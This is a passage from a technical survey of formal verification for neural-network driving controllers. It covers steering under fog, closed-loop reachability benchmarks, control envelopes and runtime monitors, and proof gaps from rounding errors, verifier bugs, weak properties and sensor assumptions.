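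Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, studied a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, using larger images and more modern networks. They divided distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. With a transformer in the controller, simulation found a crash in 3,517 cells, and the verifier proved 5,707 safe and left 776 undecided. The four random numbers could vary only between −0.01 and 0.01, and Cai and colleagues say wider ranges will need better tools. They also say that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, and they present the method as an addition to simulation and tests.

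Cai and Bak also helped to design a benchmark of this type for the annual verification competition. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, a generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a discriminator estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs. A proof establishes that the two networks agree, but because they were trained together, they could share a mistake, such as treating a vehicle at 25 m as if it were at 20 m.

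A faulty image generator can weaken a guarantee in several ways. If it can't produce images of motorcycles, the proof doesn't cover motorcycles. If it places vehicles at the wrong distance, the proof matches each distance with the wrong images. If it produces images of things that can't exist, the verifier may report violations that will never happen. Only this last fault is easy to notice, because an engineer will look at the counterexample, while the other two leave the verdict at "proved".

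### Describing one physical change exactly

A change that follows a known formula needs no generator. If a camera turns by two degrees, nearly every pixel may change, but geometry determines how. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses this to compute upper and lower pixel limits that are certain to contain the true images. The method splits a picture into separate objects, each with a rule for how it moves, and computes the limits for every pixel as the objects move. It then layers the objects back together and passes the limits to an ordinary verifier.

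One example from Estornell and colleagues is a pair of linked rods. An engineer can check a network on every picture in which the first rod is at 45 to 50 degrees and the second at 10 to 13. The formula for the picture includes both motions of the second rod, which turns about its own joint and moves with the end of the first. Estornell and colleagues criticise generator-based methods because a learned generator may leave out images that really occur. Their own method can't leave any out as long as the formulas describe the scene correctly. But their examples are simple control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the picture consists of a few flat shapes, and no one has such formulas for a street.

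Weather is harder to model than a turning camera but easier than a whole street. Fog changes the entire image, but a simulator can draw the same scene with and without it. Ghalan and colleagues used such pairs of images in their September 2026 study, which they ran in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The car moved at a constant 20 mph (8.94 m/s), and the network controlled only the steering.

### The steering study

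The car drove on two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial with tighter corners. For each road the researchers trained two networks, one in clear weather only and one in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. To get networks small enough to verify, they first trained a large network to drive and then trained smaller ones to imitate it. The smallest has 5,152 ReLUs and the largest 101,888.

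At regular positions along each road, the simulator drew a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same viewpoint. The input set consists of all the blends between them:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{degraded}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

A pixel whose brightness is 0.8 in clear weather and 0.4 in fog has a brightness of 0.6 at $s = 0.5$. Thousands of pixels change, but they all depend on one number, $s$, which makes the query manageable. The verifier splits the range of $s$ into 16 pieces and applies CROWN's linear bounds to each. Ghalan and colleagues found that, for a set this narrow, splitting it more finely helped more than adjusting the slopes of the bounds.

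The verifier then has to compare the change in steering with some limit, which the researchers derived from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so the car can stray

$$\frac{3.5 - 2.164}{2} = 0.668 \text{ m}$$

from the centre before it leaves the lane. If the steering is wrong by a constant angle $\delta$, the car turns at a rate of $v\delta/L$, where $v$ is its speed and $L = 3.005$ m is the distance between its axles. After $t$ seconds it points $v\delta t/L$ away from the direction of the lane, so it drifts sideways at $v^2\delta t/L$. After $T$ seconds it has drifted by $v^2 T^2 \delta/(2L)$. Setting this equal to 0.668 m gives the largest error the car can tolerate:

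$$\delta = \frac{2L \times 0.668}{v^2 T^2}.$$

With $T = 1.85$ s, this is about 0.84 degrees, or 0.0120 of the network's full 70-degree steering range. The tolerance applies to the average error along the whole road. The researchers first applied it to the error on the worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove cleanly, since a brief error in one direction hardly moves the car.

They also drove each network for three laps in every condition at full strength. Each cell of the table gives the greatest distance from the lane centre during those laps, followed by the verifier's result. Clear weather has no verifier result because the method measures only changes from it.

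| Road and training | ReLUs | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 5,152 | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway, mixed | 15,456 | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, proved | 0.26 m, proved | 0.16 m, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | 50,944 | 0.42 m | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, mixed | 101,888 | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not proved | 0.30 m, not proved | 0.67 m, proved |

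Driving and verification agree in 10 of the 12 cases. The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the criterion and fitted the value of $T$ there. The arterial is the fairer test, and the two agree in 4 of its 6 cases.

One of those four passed the verifier only narrowly. In low sun, the mixed-trained network used almost all of the 0.668 m margin. The proof limits how much low sun changes the steering, but the tolerance ignores the 0.40 m by which the network already strays in clear weather. A stricter criterion would subtract that error from the margin.

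### Failures between the tested strengths

The network trained only in clear weather on the arterial had an average steering error of 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so a check of those images alone would have passed it. The error was larger on blends, peaking at 1.01 times the tolerance in fog, at $s = 0.41$, and 1.87 times in low sun, at $s = 0.60$. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases. The output need not change steadily along a blend, because ReLUs switch on and off.

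This shows that checking both ends of a range is not enough, even when the range depends on a single number. It doesn't explain why the car left the road, because the failed laps took place at full strength, where the average error was within the tolerance, and nobody has driven the network at the intermediate strengths. Something similar seems to have happened in low sun on the highway, where the car left its lane although no single strength took the error outside the tolerance. Averaging may be the reason. If a network steers too far left for half of the road and too far right for the other half, its average error can be zero even if it leaves the lane twice. The verifier was correct not to pass these networks, but its criterion may not capture why they failed when driven.

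In the two cases of disagreement, fog and night with the mixed-trained network on the arterial, the car drove cleanly but the verifier could not prove the property. During a lap, the fog has the same strength everywhere, and no single strength pushes the error past the tolerance. The verifier lets the strength differ at each of 133 positions and must account for the worst combination. The researchers found actual combinations that raise the average error to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so no sound verifier could have proved the property, however tight its bounds.

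Real fog is patchy, so it is reasonable to let its strength vary. But the positions are about 14 m apart, and fog is unlikely to vary between them in just the way that always pushes the car to the same side. A property that limited the change in fog between neighbouring positions would be more realistic. There is also some evidence that the refusal in fog reflected a real weakness. When Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks for the arterial and applied a stricter driving test, none passed, and every network that reached the fog stage failed it.

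### Blended fog and real fog

The blends contain no learned part, but they can still misrepresent the weather. Fog dims distant objects more than near ones. Suppose full fog lets through 63% of the light from a lane marking 10 m away and 10% from one at 50 m. In fog of half that density, the figures would be 79% and 32%. A half-and-half blend of the clear and foggy images gives 82% and 55%, so the distant marking is far too visible. A blend of day and night is even less realistic, because it combines half-strength sunlight with half-strength headlights. The failure at $s = 0.41$ may therefore occur on an image that no camera will ever record. Ghalan and colleagues raise the same objection to large sets of pixel changes.

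The researchers tried a physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog, so they dropped it. They also left out rain, because the simulator varies it randomly over time and two fixed images can't represent that. Even the full-strength images come from a simulator, and the study contains no evidence about a real camera. The proof covers every strength of blended fog at each chosen position, but not the 14 m between one position and the next.

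Finally, the verdicts depend on the fitted constant $T$, the time that a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. The tolerance changes with the square of $T$. Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway verdict stays the same across a range of $T$ whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end and which includes 1.5 s, a typical human reaction time. Some of the arterial results are more sensitive to $T$. Shortening $T$ by only 1% would bring the fog error of 1.01 within the tolerance, and at 1.5 s the errors for the combinations that the mixed-trained network failed on would fall to about 0.8. An analysis that followed the car's position from one steering command to the next would not need such a constant.

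## From one decision to a whole drive

A network can obey a rule at every step of a drive and still crash. For example, the network that controls following distance must brake at 4 m/s² or more whenever the gap is too short. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, only 20 m apart, when the car in front starts to brake at 8 m/s². The network obeys the rule by immediately braking at 4 m/s², but 3.2 seconds later its car hits the other at more than 12 m/s. It needed a gap of 39 m to stop in time.

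A network can also break the rule without causing harm. If the gap is 70 m and the network brakes a tenth of a second late, the car needs another 2.5 m to stop, but it had 31 m to spare. A verifier that checks single outputs would report a violation here, but would return "proved" for the network that crashed.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained networks to imitate a production car's adaptive cruise control, then checked conditions only on single acceleration outputs. They had no car simulator, so they drew speeds and distances at random, a million combinations for each of 16 settings. In about a quarter of these combinations, the speeds imply that the car ahead is driving backwards. A network can learn a control formula from such samples, but they don't form a continuous drive. To find out whether a car keeps its distance, an engineer has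 to close the loop, so that each command changes the next gap the network receives.

### Following a set of states

A closed-loop tool starts from a set of states, where a state lists the position, speed and acceleration of each car. It then repeats three steps:

1. It computes bounds on all the commands that the network can give for states in the set, using static analysis.
2. It uses the equations of motion to compute where the cars can be at every moment until the next command.
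3. It takes the set of states at the end of that period as the start of the next round.

Together, the sets from all the rounds contain every state the cars can reach. If none of them includes a collision, no drive from the starting set leads to one within the time analysed. As in static analysis, the tools usually have to enlarge the sets to store them, and each enlargement carries over into the next round.

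Suppose a car starts up to 1 m to the left or right of the lane centre, and every second the network moves it back by half its offset. After ten seconds, the car is within a millimetre of the centre. A tool that uses plain intervals starts with an offset between −1 and 1 m and a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m. Intervals don't record that the correction depends on the offset, so the tool must allow for a car that is 1 m to the left and moves another 0.5 m left. Its range of possible offsets grows to ±1.5 m after one second, ±2.25 m after two and almost ±58 m after ten.

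Better tools describe the offset and the correction with the same variables, as zonotopes do, so the range halves every second as it should. The bounds on the network still add slack. If the slack is a constant 0.1 m on each side every second, the range still shrinks and settles at ±0.2 m. But larger sets usually have looser bounds. If the slack is 60% of the current range, the range grows by 10% every second, and the proof eventually fails even though every real car is approaching the centre. As in open loop, splitting the starting set helps, but each piece needs its own analysis.

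### The 2026 cruise-control benchmark

The annual ARCH workshop on verifying computer-controlled physical systems includes a friendly competition for closed-loop tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 problems.

One problem is adaptive cruise control. The network's car starts between 10 and 11 m along the road at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 m at 32 to 32.2 m/s and then receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². For the next 5 seconds, the gap must stay at or above

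$$D_{\text{safe}} = 10 + 1.4\,v,$$

where $v$ is the speed of the network's car. This is about 52 m at the start. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and gives a new command every 0.1 s, so a tool has to follow it through 50 decisions.

All four tools proved the property. The table also gives their times for a second problem, in which a small robot must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal area after 6 seconds.

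| Tool | Cruise control | Robot, ordinary training | Robot, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.2 s | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.5 s | not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | 0.1 s | no result | 32.6 s |

The times for immrax are not comparable with the others because it treats the network as adjusting its command continuously instead of every 0.1 s. This difference can also change the result, as on a pendulum problem where the other three tools proved that the network meets its requirement, but immrax found that the same network violates it under continuous control.

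A car can satisfy the cruise-control property without braking. In the least favourable start, the gap is 79 m and the network's car is travelling at 30.2 m/s. If the car held that speed, the gap would be about 67 m after 5 seconds, well above the required 52 m, and would become too short only after six to seven seconds. The proof therefore rules out dangerous acceleration by the network, but it doesn't show that the network brakes when it needs to.

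The robot problem compares two ways of training a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The ordinary network learned from single states, while the robust one learned from whole sets of states, much like the networks trained with interval bounds. To prove the property for the ordinary network, CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly and took about 180 times as long as for the robust one. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the ordinary network and 25 for the robust one. Sasaki and colleagues do not compare how well the two networks steer, so it is unclear whether the robust one steers worse.

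No tool solved the spacecraft docking problem as originally set, in which the speed limit falls as the two spacecraft get closer. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its reachable set grew so quickly over the 40 seconds that it could prove nothing. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the non-linear speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little margin. At the closest starting position, the limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest starting speed is 0.396 m/s.

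Frequent decisions also make verification harder. In a problem about balancing a pole on a cart, the network gives 50 commands a second for 10 seconds. CORA proved the property only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, and CROWN-Reach neither proved nor disproved it. The competition's networks, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, are much smaller than the largest networks that tools can check in open loop.

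The result of a closed-loop analysis also depends on how everyone else in the loop behaves. In another problem, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot chooses how hard to accelerate. For one starting climb rate, the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but come too close if the pilot always chooses the worst one. An engineer who can't predict what other people will do has to allow for all their possible choices.

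### A proof with no time limit

A drive lasts much longer than 5 seconds, and running the analysis for longer gives errors more time to build up. To avoid this, the engineer can use induction, which means looking for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted action. If the invariant also rules out a collision, the car is safe for a drive of any length.

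*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) does this for a highway case study set for the ABZ 2025 conference. It uses differential dynamic logic, in which a formula can combine the steps of a program with the differential equations of a moving car. The model has a single lane and one other car, which may brake or accelerate freely within physical limits. The car controlled by the network receives a command at least every $T$ seconds and can always brake at $b$ or more.

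When the other car is ahead, the invariant is that the two cars could both brake now and stop without touching, even if the other car braked at its maximum, $B$. If $d$ is the gap, $v$ the speed of the network's car and $v_o$ the speed of the other, this means

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_o^2}{2B},$$

together with the condition that the cars are not already touching. Braking at $b$ or more preserves the invariant. Holding the speed or accelerating at $a$ may not, because the car travels on for up to $T$ seconds and may then have to brake from a higher speed. The controller may therefore choose $a$ only if the gap exceeds the right-hand side by at least

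$$\left(\frac{a}{b} + 1\right)\left(vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\right).$$

With both cars at 25 m/s, $b = 4$ m/s², $B = 8$ m/s² and $T = 1$ s, the permitted actions are as follows.

| Gap | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Below 39 m | Outside the invariant, so no action has a guarantee |
| 39 to 64 m | Brake |
| 64 to 78 m | Brake or hold speed |
| Above 78 m | Brake, hold speed or accelerate at 2 m/s² |

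The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance for these values is also 78 m, because both calculations use the same worst case. The 20 m crash in the opening example started from a state outside the invariant.

A set of permitted actions like this is called a control envelope. The researchers proved their envelope safe in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover. The main proof took about 15 seconds of computer time, but people had to find the invariant. The proof keeps the speeds, braking limits and reaction time as symbols, so it holds for any values that satisfy the model's general conditions. The researchers used the same approach to prove the case where the other car is behind and the safe action is to accelerate instead of brake.

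A network satisfies the envelope if it outputs a permitted action in every state that satisfies the invariant. A verifier can check this one decision at a time, without following the car over time. The induction then extends the result to the whole drive. The induction was missing for the rule in the opening example, because nobody had shown that obeying the rule would keep the car in states from which it could still stop.

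In the case study, the network scores three actions (brake, hold speed and accelerate) and the car takes the highest-scoring one. The property contains squared speeds and a complicated combination of "and" and "or", so Prebet and colleagues checked it with NCubeV, a verifier built for such conditions.

Their first network failed. NCubeV took 3.6 hours to list 14,917 regions of counterexamples. Simulations starting from these regions produced 538 crashes in the simulator's ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

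The researchers trained a second, smaller network in traffic with frequent emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test drives with the car ahead braking hard. By the $3/r$ rule, this supports a crash rate below 0.3% for similar starts. But the verifier still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, and simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with hard braking. The proof of unlimited duration therefore holds for the envelope but does not extend to either network.

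### When the simulator disagrees with the specification

The same work exposed several differences between the case study's written specification and highway-env, the simulator supplied with it. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" changes the target to 15 and the car speeds up. Proofs based on the specification don't apply to such a car, so Prebet and colleagues trained their own networks with direct commands.

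The simulator also made driving too easy. Cars ahead rarely braked hard, and the network's car always braked at full force, although the specification allows weaker brakes. Training there does little to teach a network to handle either danger. In 1,000 test drives where the car ahead braked hard and the network's car had the weaker brakes, the first network crashed 996 times. All of these drives started from states where a crash was avoidable.

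Some simulated crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with hard braking, the second network's car crashed even if it made an emergency stop. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with shorter steps. Almost all the other crashes, which the network caused, remained.

Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct throughout, but they acknowledge that in other projects the simulator may be more accurate. The proof can't show which one matches a real car.

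### Analysing the program around the network

The problem with "brake" was in ordinary code between the network and the simulated car. Real cars have such code too. In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues analysed a program together with the network it calls. Their test case, Racetrack, is a C program of about 400 lines that moves a vehicle across a grid with obstacles. At each step, the program calls a network with 14 inputs and 64 neurons in each hidden layer to choose one of nine accelerations.

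Christakis and colleagues connected two existing tools, one that analyses the program and one that analyses the network, because neither is enough on its own. The program analyser alone must allow for any acceleration the network might return, and it could not prove for any of the tested maps that the vehicle avoids obstacles. The network analyser alone must cover positions and speeds that the program never passes to the network. When the tools are connected, the program analyser computes which inputs can reach the network, the network analyser computes which outputs can result, and the program analyser continues with those outputs.

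Representing the network's possible choices as a single interval can lose information. If the network can choose only accelerations number 1 and number 7, the interval also includes numbers 2 to 6, and one of those might lead into a wall. The researchers therefore used a representation that can store separate ranges.

They made the problem harder by randomly replacing the network's choice of acceleration with zero, except close to obstacles. With this noise switched off within three cells of an obstacle, they proved that the vehicle reaches the goal within 50 steps without a crash for the vast majority of starting positions. When they allowed noise closer to obstacles, they could prove this for fewer positions.

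Checking each starting position took 12 to 19 minutes on average, and the network accounted for only 16% to 30% of that time. Racetrack is also much simpler than the software in a car, since it uses whole numbers and a fixed map. For a real vehicle, the code around the network could therefore be as big an obstacle to a proof as the network itself.

### Checking each action at run time

A developer who can't prove that a network stays within an envelope can still enforce the envelope while the car is driving. A small program called a monitor checks each action before the car carries it out, and replaces any action outside the envelope with a fallback such as braking. The proof then covers any network, even one far too large for a verifier, because the car only carries out permitted actions.

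A shield is a less drastic version of a monitor. It takes the network's next-best action that the envelope permits, rather than switching straight to the fallback. At a gap of 70 m in the table above, a shield could replace "accelerate" with "hold speed", while a monitor would brake.

Prebet and colleagues tried the monitor and the shield on the first network, which had crashed in 996 of 1,000 drives behind a hard-braking car. With either one, it did not crash. The average reward, the simulator's measure of driving quality, rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The shielded network held its speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitored one never did. The researchers wrote this monitor in Python, so it lacks the stronger guarantee of an existing toolchain that generates monitors with verified arithmetic.

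The main drawback of an envelope is that it rejects many actions that would have caused no harm, because it allows for the worst braking by the car ahead, which seldom happens. With the values in the table, a car at 25 m/s must brake whenever the gap is below 64 m, or about 2.6 seconds of driving. Much of that distance comes from the one-second reaction time. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the car can hold its speed at gaps above about 42 m. Faster checks can't lower that threshold below 39 m, a limit that depends on the assumed brakes.

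The model behind the envelope must also match the car and its surroundings. A monitor that receives a wrong distance will approve the wrong actions. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, measured how often a verified model fits a practical driving system. The study examined the controller that steers the car along a planned path in Autoware, an open-source platform for automated driving. It uses conventional formulas instead of a neural network, and the proof covers path following but not collision avoidance.

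Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified vehicle stays close to an arc leading to its next target point, and that there are commands that bring it there at the right speed. The proof assumes limits on the commands, such as an acceleration of at most 1.5 m/s². He then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using two simulators, and checked whether recorded stretches of the drives met these assumptions. The table shows the results when a car has to pass within 0.2 m of the target point with a speed error of at most 0.8 m/s.

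| Recorded stretch | Basic simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Assumptions hold, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Assumptions broken on the way, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Assumptions broken on the way, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Assumptions already broken at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |

While the assumptions held, no car missed its target at any of the tolerances Ishii tested. This is useful evidence because the proof shows only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware will issue them. But the model did not fit about 16% of the stretches in the basic simulator and 23% in the more detailed one, so the proof does not cover those stretches.

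How useful an alarm is depends on the tolerance. With the tolerances in the table, most cars that broke the assumptions on the way missed their target. With a speed tolerance of 3.2 m/s instead, three-quarters of such cars in the basic simulator still reached it, so most alarms would have been false. Ishii checked the recordings after the drives but considers the method fast enough to run during a drive, and leaves intervention by the monitor to future work.

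### When no safe action remains

A monitor can choose only among the available actions. Prebet and colleagues exclude starting states in which a crash may be unavoidable, since no controller can guarantee safety there. In their model, the car never enters such a state later, because the other car stays in the same lane and obeys the assumed limits. On a real road, another driver can cut in 20 m ahead and put the car outside the envelope, even if the network has made no error.

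A car ahead and another behind can cause a similar problem. The envelope for the car ahead may require braking while the envelope for the car behind requires acceleration. The model contains only one other car, so the two proofs don't determine what to do.

Hard braking is still the obvious fallback after a cut-in, and it may well work. The guarantee assumes that the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s², which is rare, and that the network's own car brakes at only 4 m/s². If the network's car can also brake at 8 m/s² and responds quickly, a gap of 20 m is enough when both cars are travelling at the same speed. The developer has to test this fallback separately, because the proof doesn't apply once the car has left the envelope.

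## What a proof leaves out, and what may be claimed from it

A "proved" verdict applies to a mathematical description of a network. The car runs a program made from that description on a particular chip, takes input from real sensors, and shares the road with other drivers. Any of these can differ from what the proof assumes, and the verifier can contain errors.

### Rounding in the deployed network

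Most verifiers ignore the rounding in the car's computer. Single-precision arithmetic, a common choice for networks, keeps 24 binary digits of a number. It can't store $2^{24} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$, so

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$$

comes to 0 instead of 1. The order of the steps matters too. A computer that starts with $2^{24} - 2^{24}$ and then adds 1 gets the right answer, even in single precision.

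In an ordinary network, such errors are usually tiny. The small lane-change network never exceeds 2 m/s in exact arithmetic, and rounding would change that by less than a millionth, so the rule's limit of 2.5 m/s is safe. But somebody can build a network in which the error is large. Suppose a supplier adds this term to the output:

$$3\left(1 - \left((2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}\right)\right).$$

In exact arithmetic the term is zero, so the network still satisfies the rule and a verifier can prove it. The car's computer uses single precision, in which the term is 3, so the suggested value is between 3 and 5 m/s and breaks the rule for every input.

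Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this kind of trick a deployment-sensitive backdoor, because features of the car's computer trigger it without any special input. They built networks that detect the precision or the order of the computer's operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Jia and Rinard attacked verified networks through rounding in 2021, but according to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

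A verifier can allow for its own rounding and still miss errors caused by a different order of operations. Interval arithmetic rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between them. In the example above, a verifier that subtracts first gets an interval from 1 to 1, because nothing needs rounding. A chip that adds first outputs 0, which is outside that interval. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units, so the order can even change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound under those conditions.

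An attack would require access to the network and some knowledge of the car's computer, and is a realistic worry mainly for a car maker that buys networks from a supplier. Accidental rounding errors are easier to handle. The developer can leave a margin between the proved bound and the rule's limit, and can fix the precision and the order of operations in the car. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a bounded rounding error.

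A more thorough remedy is to verify the code that runs in the car. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes extracting a network's low-level implementation as plain C code and checking it with general-purpose software verifiers, which can account for every rounding step. This works in principle, but the tools can't yet handle the scale of the problem, and half of those tested gave a noticeable number of wrong verdicts. Their developers have since fixed most of these errors, partly because the benchmark exposed them.

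Rounding can also make it unclear whether a property holds. Suppose the small network's limit were exactly 2 m/s, which its output never exceeds for inputs within their range. A checker that allowed inputs up to 0.0001 outside that range would accept (1.0001, 1), with an output of 2.0002, as a violation of a true property. The annual verification competition used to allow such tolerances. Since 2026, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the input must lie exactly within the stated set. If the output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample no longer counts against tools that returned "proved". The organisers run every counterexample in the same fixed version of the software, so anyone can repeat the result, although a borderline case might still come out differently on another computer.

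### Errors in the verifier

When a verifier wrongly returns "proved", the developer has no counterexample to check. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such errors with networks trained to have counterexamples that a standard attack does not find. A verifier that returns "proved" for one of these networks must be wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, all well-established tools.

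The competition has adopted this test. In 2025 every instance of its SoundnessBench benchmark had a counterexample, and the networks had about 1.7 million parameters. Kaulen and colleagues also class SAT ReLU as a test of verifiers. Its networks are much smaller, with 100 to 35,000 parameters.

The competition's 150-point penalty is another safeguard. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing "proved" gains points on average only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. Guessing can still gain points on some benchmarks. The VGG-16 set had 17 true properties and one violation, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have gained 20 points. The penalty also applies only if somebody finds a counterexample. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark removed most images with known violations, and they warn that their benchmark may therefore fail to expose an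 unsound verifier.

One entry in the competition, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and returns "proved" if it finds no violation, without attempting a proof. Its developer describes this verdict as high-confidence but unsound. ACT, a new entry in 2026, compares sample runs with its own bounds to look for bugs. If a tool claimed that the small network never exceeds 1.8 m/s, a single run at (1, 1) would show the error, because the output there is 2. But sample runs can miss errors in a verifier, as they can in a network.

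The direct remedy would be to prove the verifier correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers this close to infeasible, because a mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms. It is easier to have the verifier write down its reasons as a certificate and to check them with a separate, much simpler program. For the rule $y \le 2.5$, a certificate for the small network could consist of four cases:

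| Left-hand ReLU | Right-hand ReLU | Output | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $y = 2a$ | twice $a \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| on | off | $y = a + b$ | $a \le 1$ and $b \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| off | on | $y = a - b$ | $a \le 1$ and $-b \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| off | off | $y = 0$ | none | $y = 0$ |

The checker confirms that the four cases cover every possibility, then does the multiplications and additions.

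The checker can still make mistakes. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of fractions, which a checker can process exactly. Researchers have also written a checker in a language that lets them run the program and prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

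Proofs for larger networks can be enormous because they must justify each case the solver considers. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the solver learned but the final proof doesn't need. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut proof-checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verification itself took 7% to 20% longer.

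*PICID* (2025), from the same group, reports that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs, each in its own format. The tool it introduces, also called PICID, combines Marabou with a solver for logical formulas and writes its proofs in Alethe, an existing standard format, so that an independent checker can read them. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. Because so few verifiers produce proofs, a developer may have to choose between the tool that settles the most questions and one whose answers someone else can check.

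### Properties that are too weak

A network that always outputs 0 m/s satisfies the lane-change rule. So does one that always moves right at 3 m/s, because the rule limits only leftward speed. A developer can catch such networks by adding properties that require the network to act, such as by suggesting some leftward speed when the left lane is empty and the car ahead is much slower. No traffic law requires drivers to overtake, so this condition must come from the product's own requirements. Ordinary driving tests would also quickly expose a car that never changes lane.

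A mistake in the input set can make a property trivially true for every network. If an engineer accidentally requires $a \ge 1.2$ in one line and $a \le 1$ in another, no input satisfies both, and the verifier correctly returns "proved". To catch this, the engineer can remove the condition on the output and check that the verifier can find an input in the set. The engineer can also tighten the limit until the property fails. For the small network, a limit of 1.9 m/s should produce a counterexample, and if it doesn't, the query is wrong.

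Ghalan and colleagues found a harmless case of this in their own steering study. Their method measures only changes from clear weather, so all four clear-weather cases are automatically "certified". The researchers label these verdicts vacuous.

The limit in the fortiss highway study is also weak. Two cars 1.8 m wide, side by side in the middle of lanes 3.5 m wide, are 1.7 m apart. At 3 m/s, the limit that the solver proved for the largest network, one would hit the other in less than 0.6 seconds. A lane change that takes five seconds has an average sideways speed of only 0.7 m/s, and only the two smallest networks in the results stayed below that speed. The proof for the largest network rules out a violent swerve but not a move into an occupied lane. In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues describe the stronger goal of making it impossible for the network to suggest moving into the right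 lane when a vehicle is there.

### Wrong assumptions about sensors and drivers

A property refers to the numbers that the network receives, which may not match the road conditions that a traffic rule refers to. The property for the following-distance network covers gaps of up to 67.25 m. If the radar can overestimate a gap by 2 m, the network may receive 68 m when the true gap is 66 m, and the proof doesn't apply. The engineer can fix this by extending the input set to 69.25 m. Extending the set works for errors with a known limit, but not if the radar misses the car ahead completely, because no reasonable input set for "a car is 66 m ahead" includes the readings for an empty road.

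Assumptions about other drivers can fail in the same way. The safe distance of 78 m in the earlier example allows for a car ahead that brakes at 8 m/s². If that car instead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the car behind needs about 117 m, so a correct proof based on 78 m would not prevent it from crashing.

Engineers can test such assumptions before the car goes on sale and monitor them while it drives. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, stress that verification guarantees safety only within the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic the vehicle was designed for. They propose tools that use the car's design and models of its sensors to derive a condition under which the car is safe. The condition is stated in terms of what the sensors measure, so a monitor in the car can check it. The main difficulties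 are building good sensor models and avoiding false alarms.

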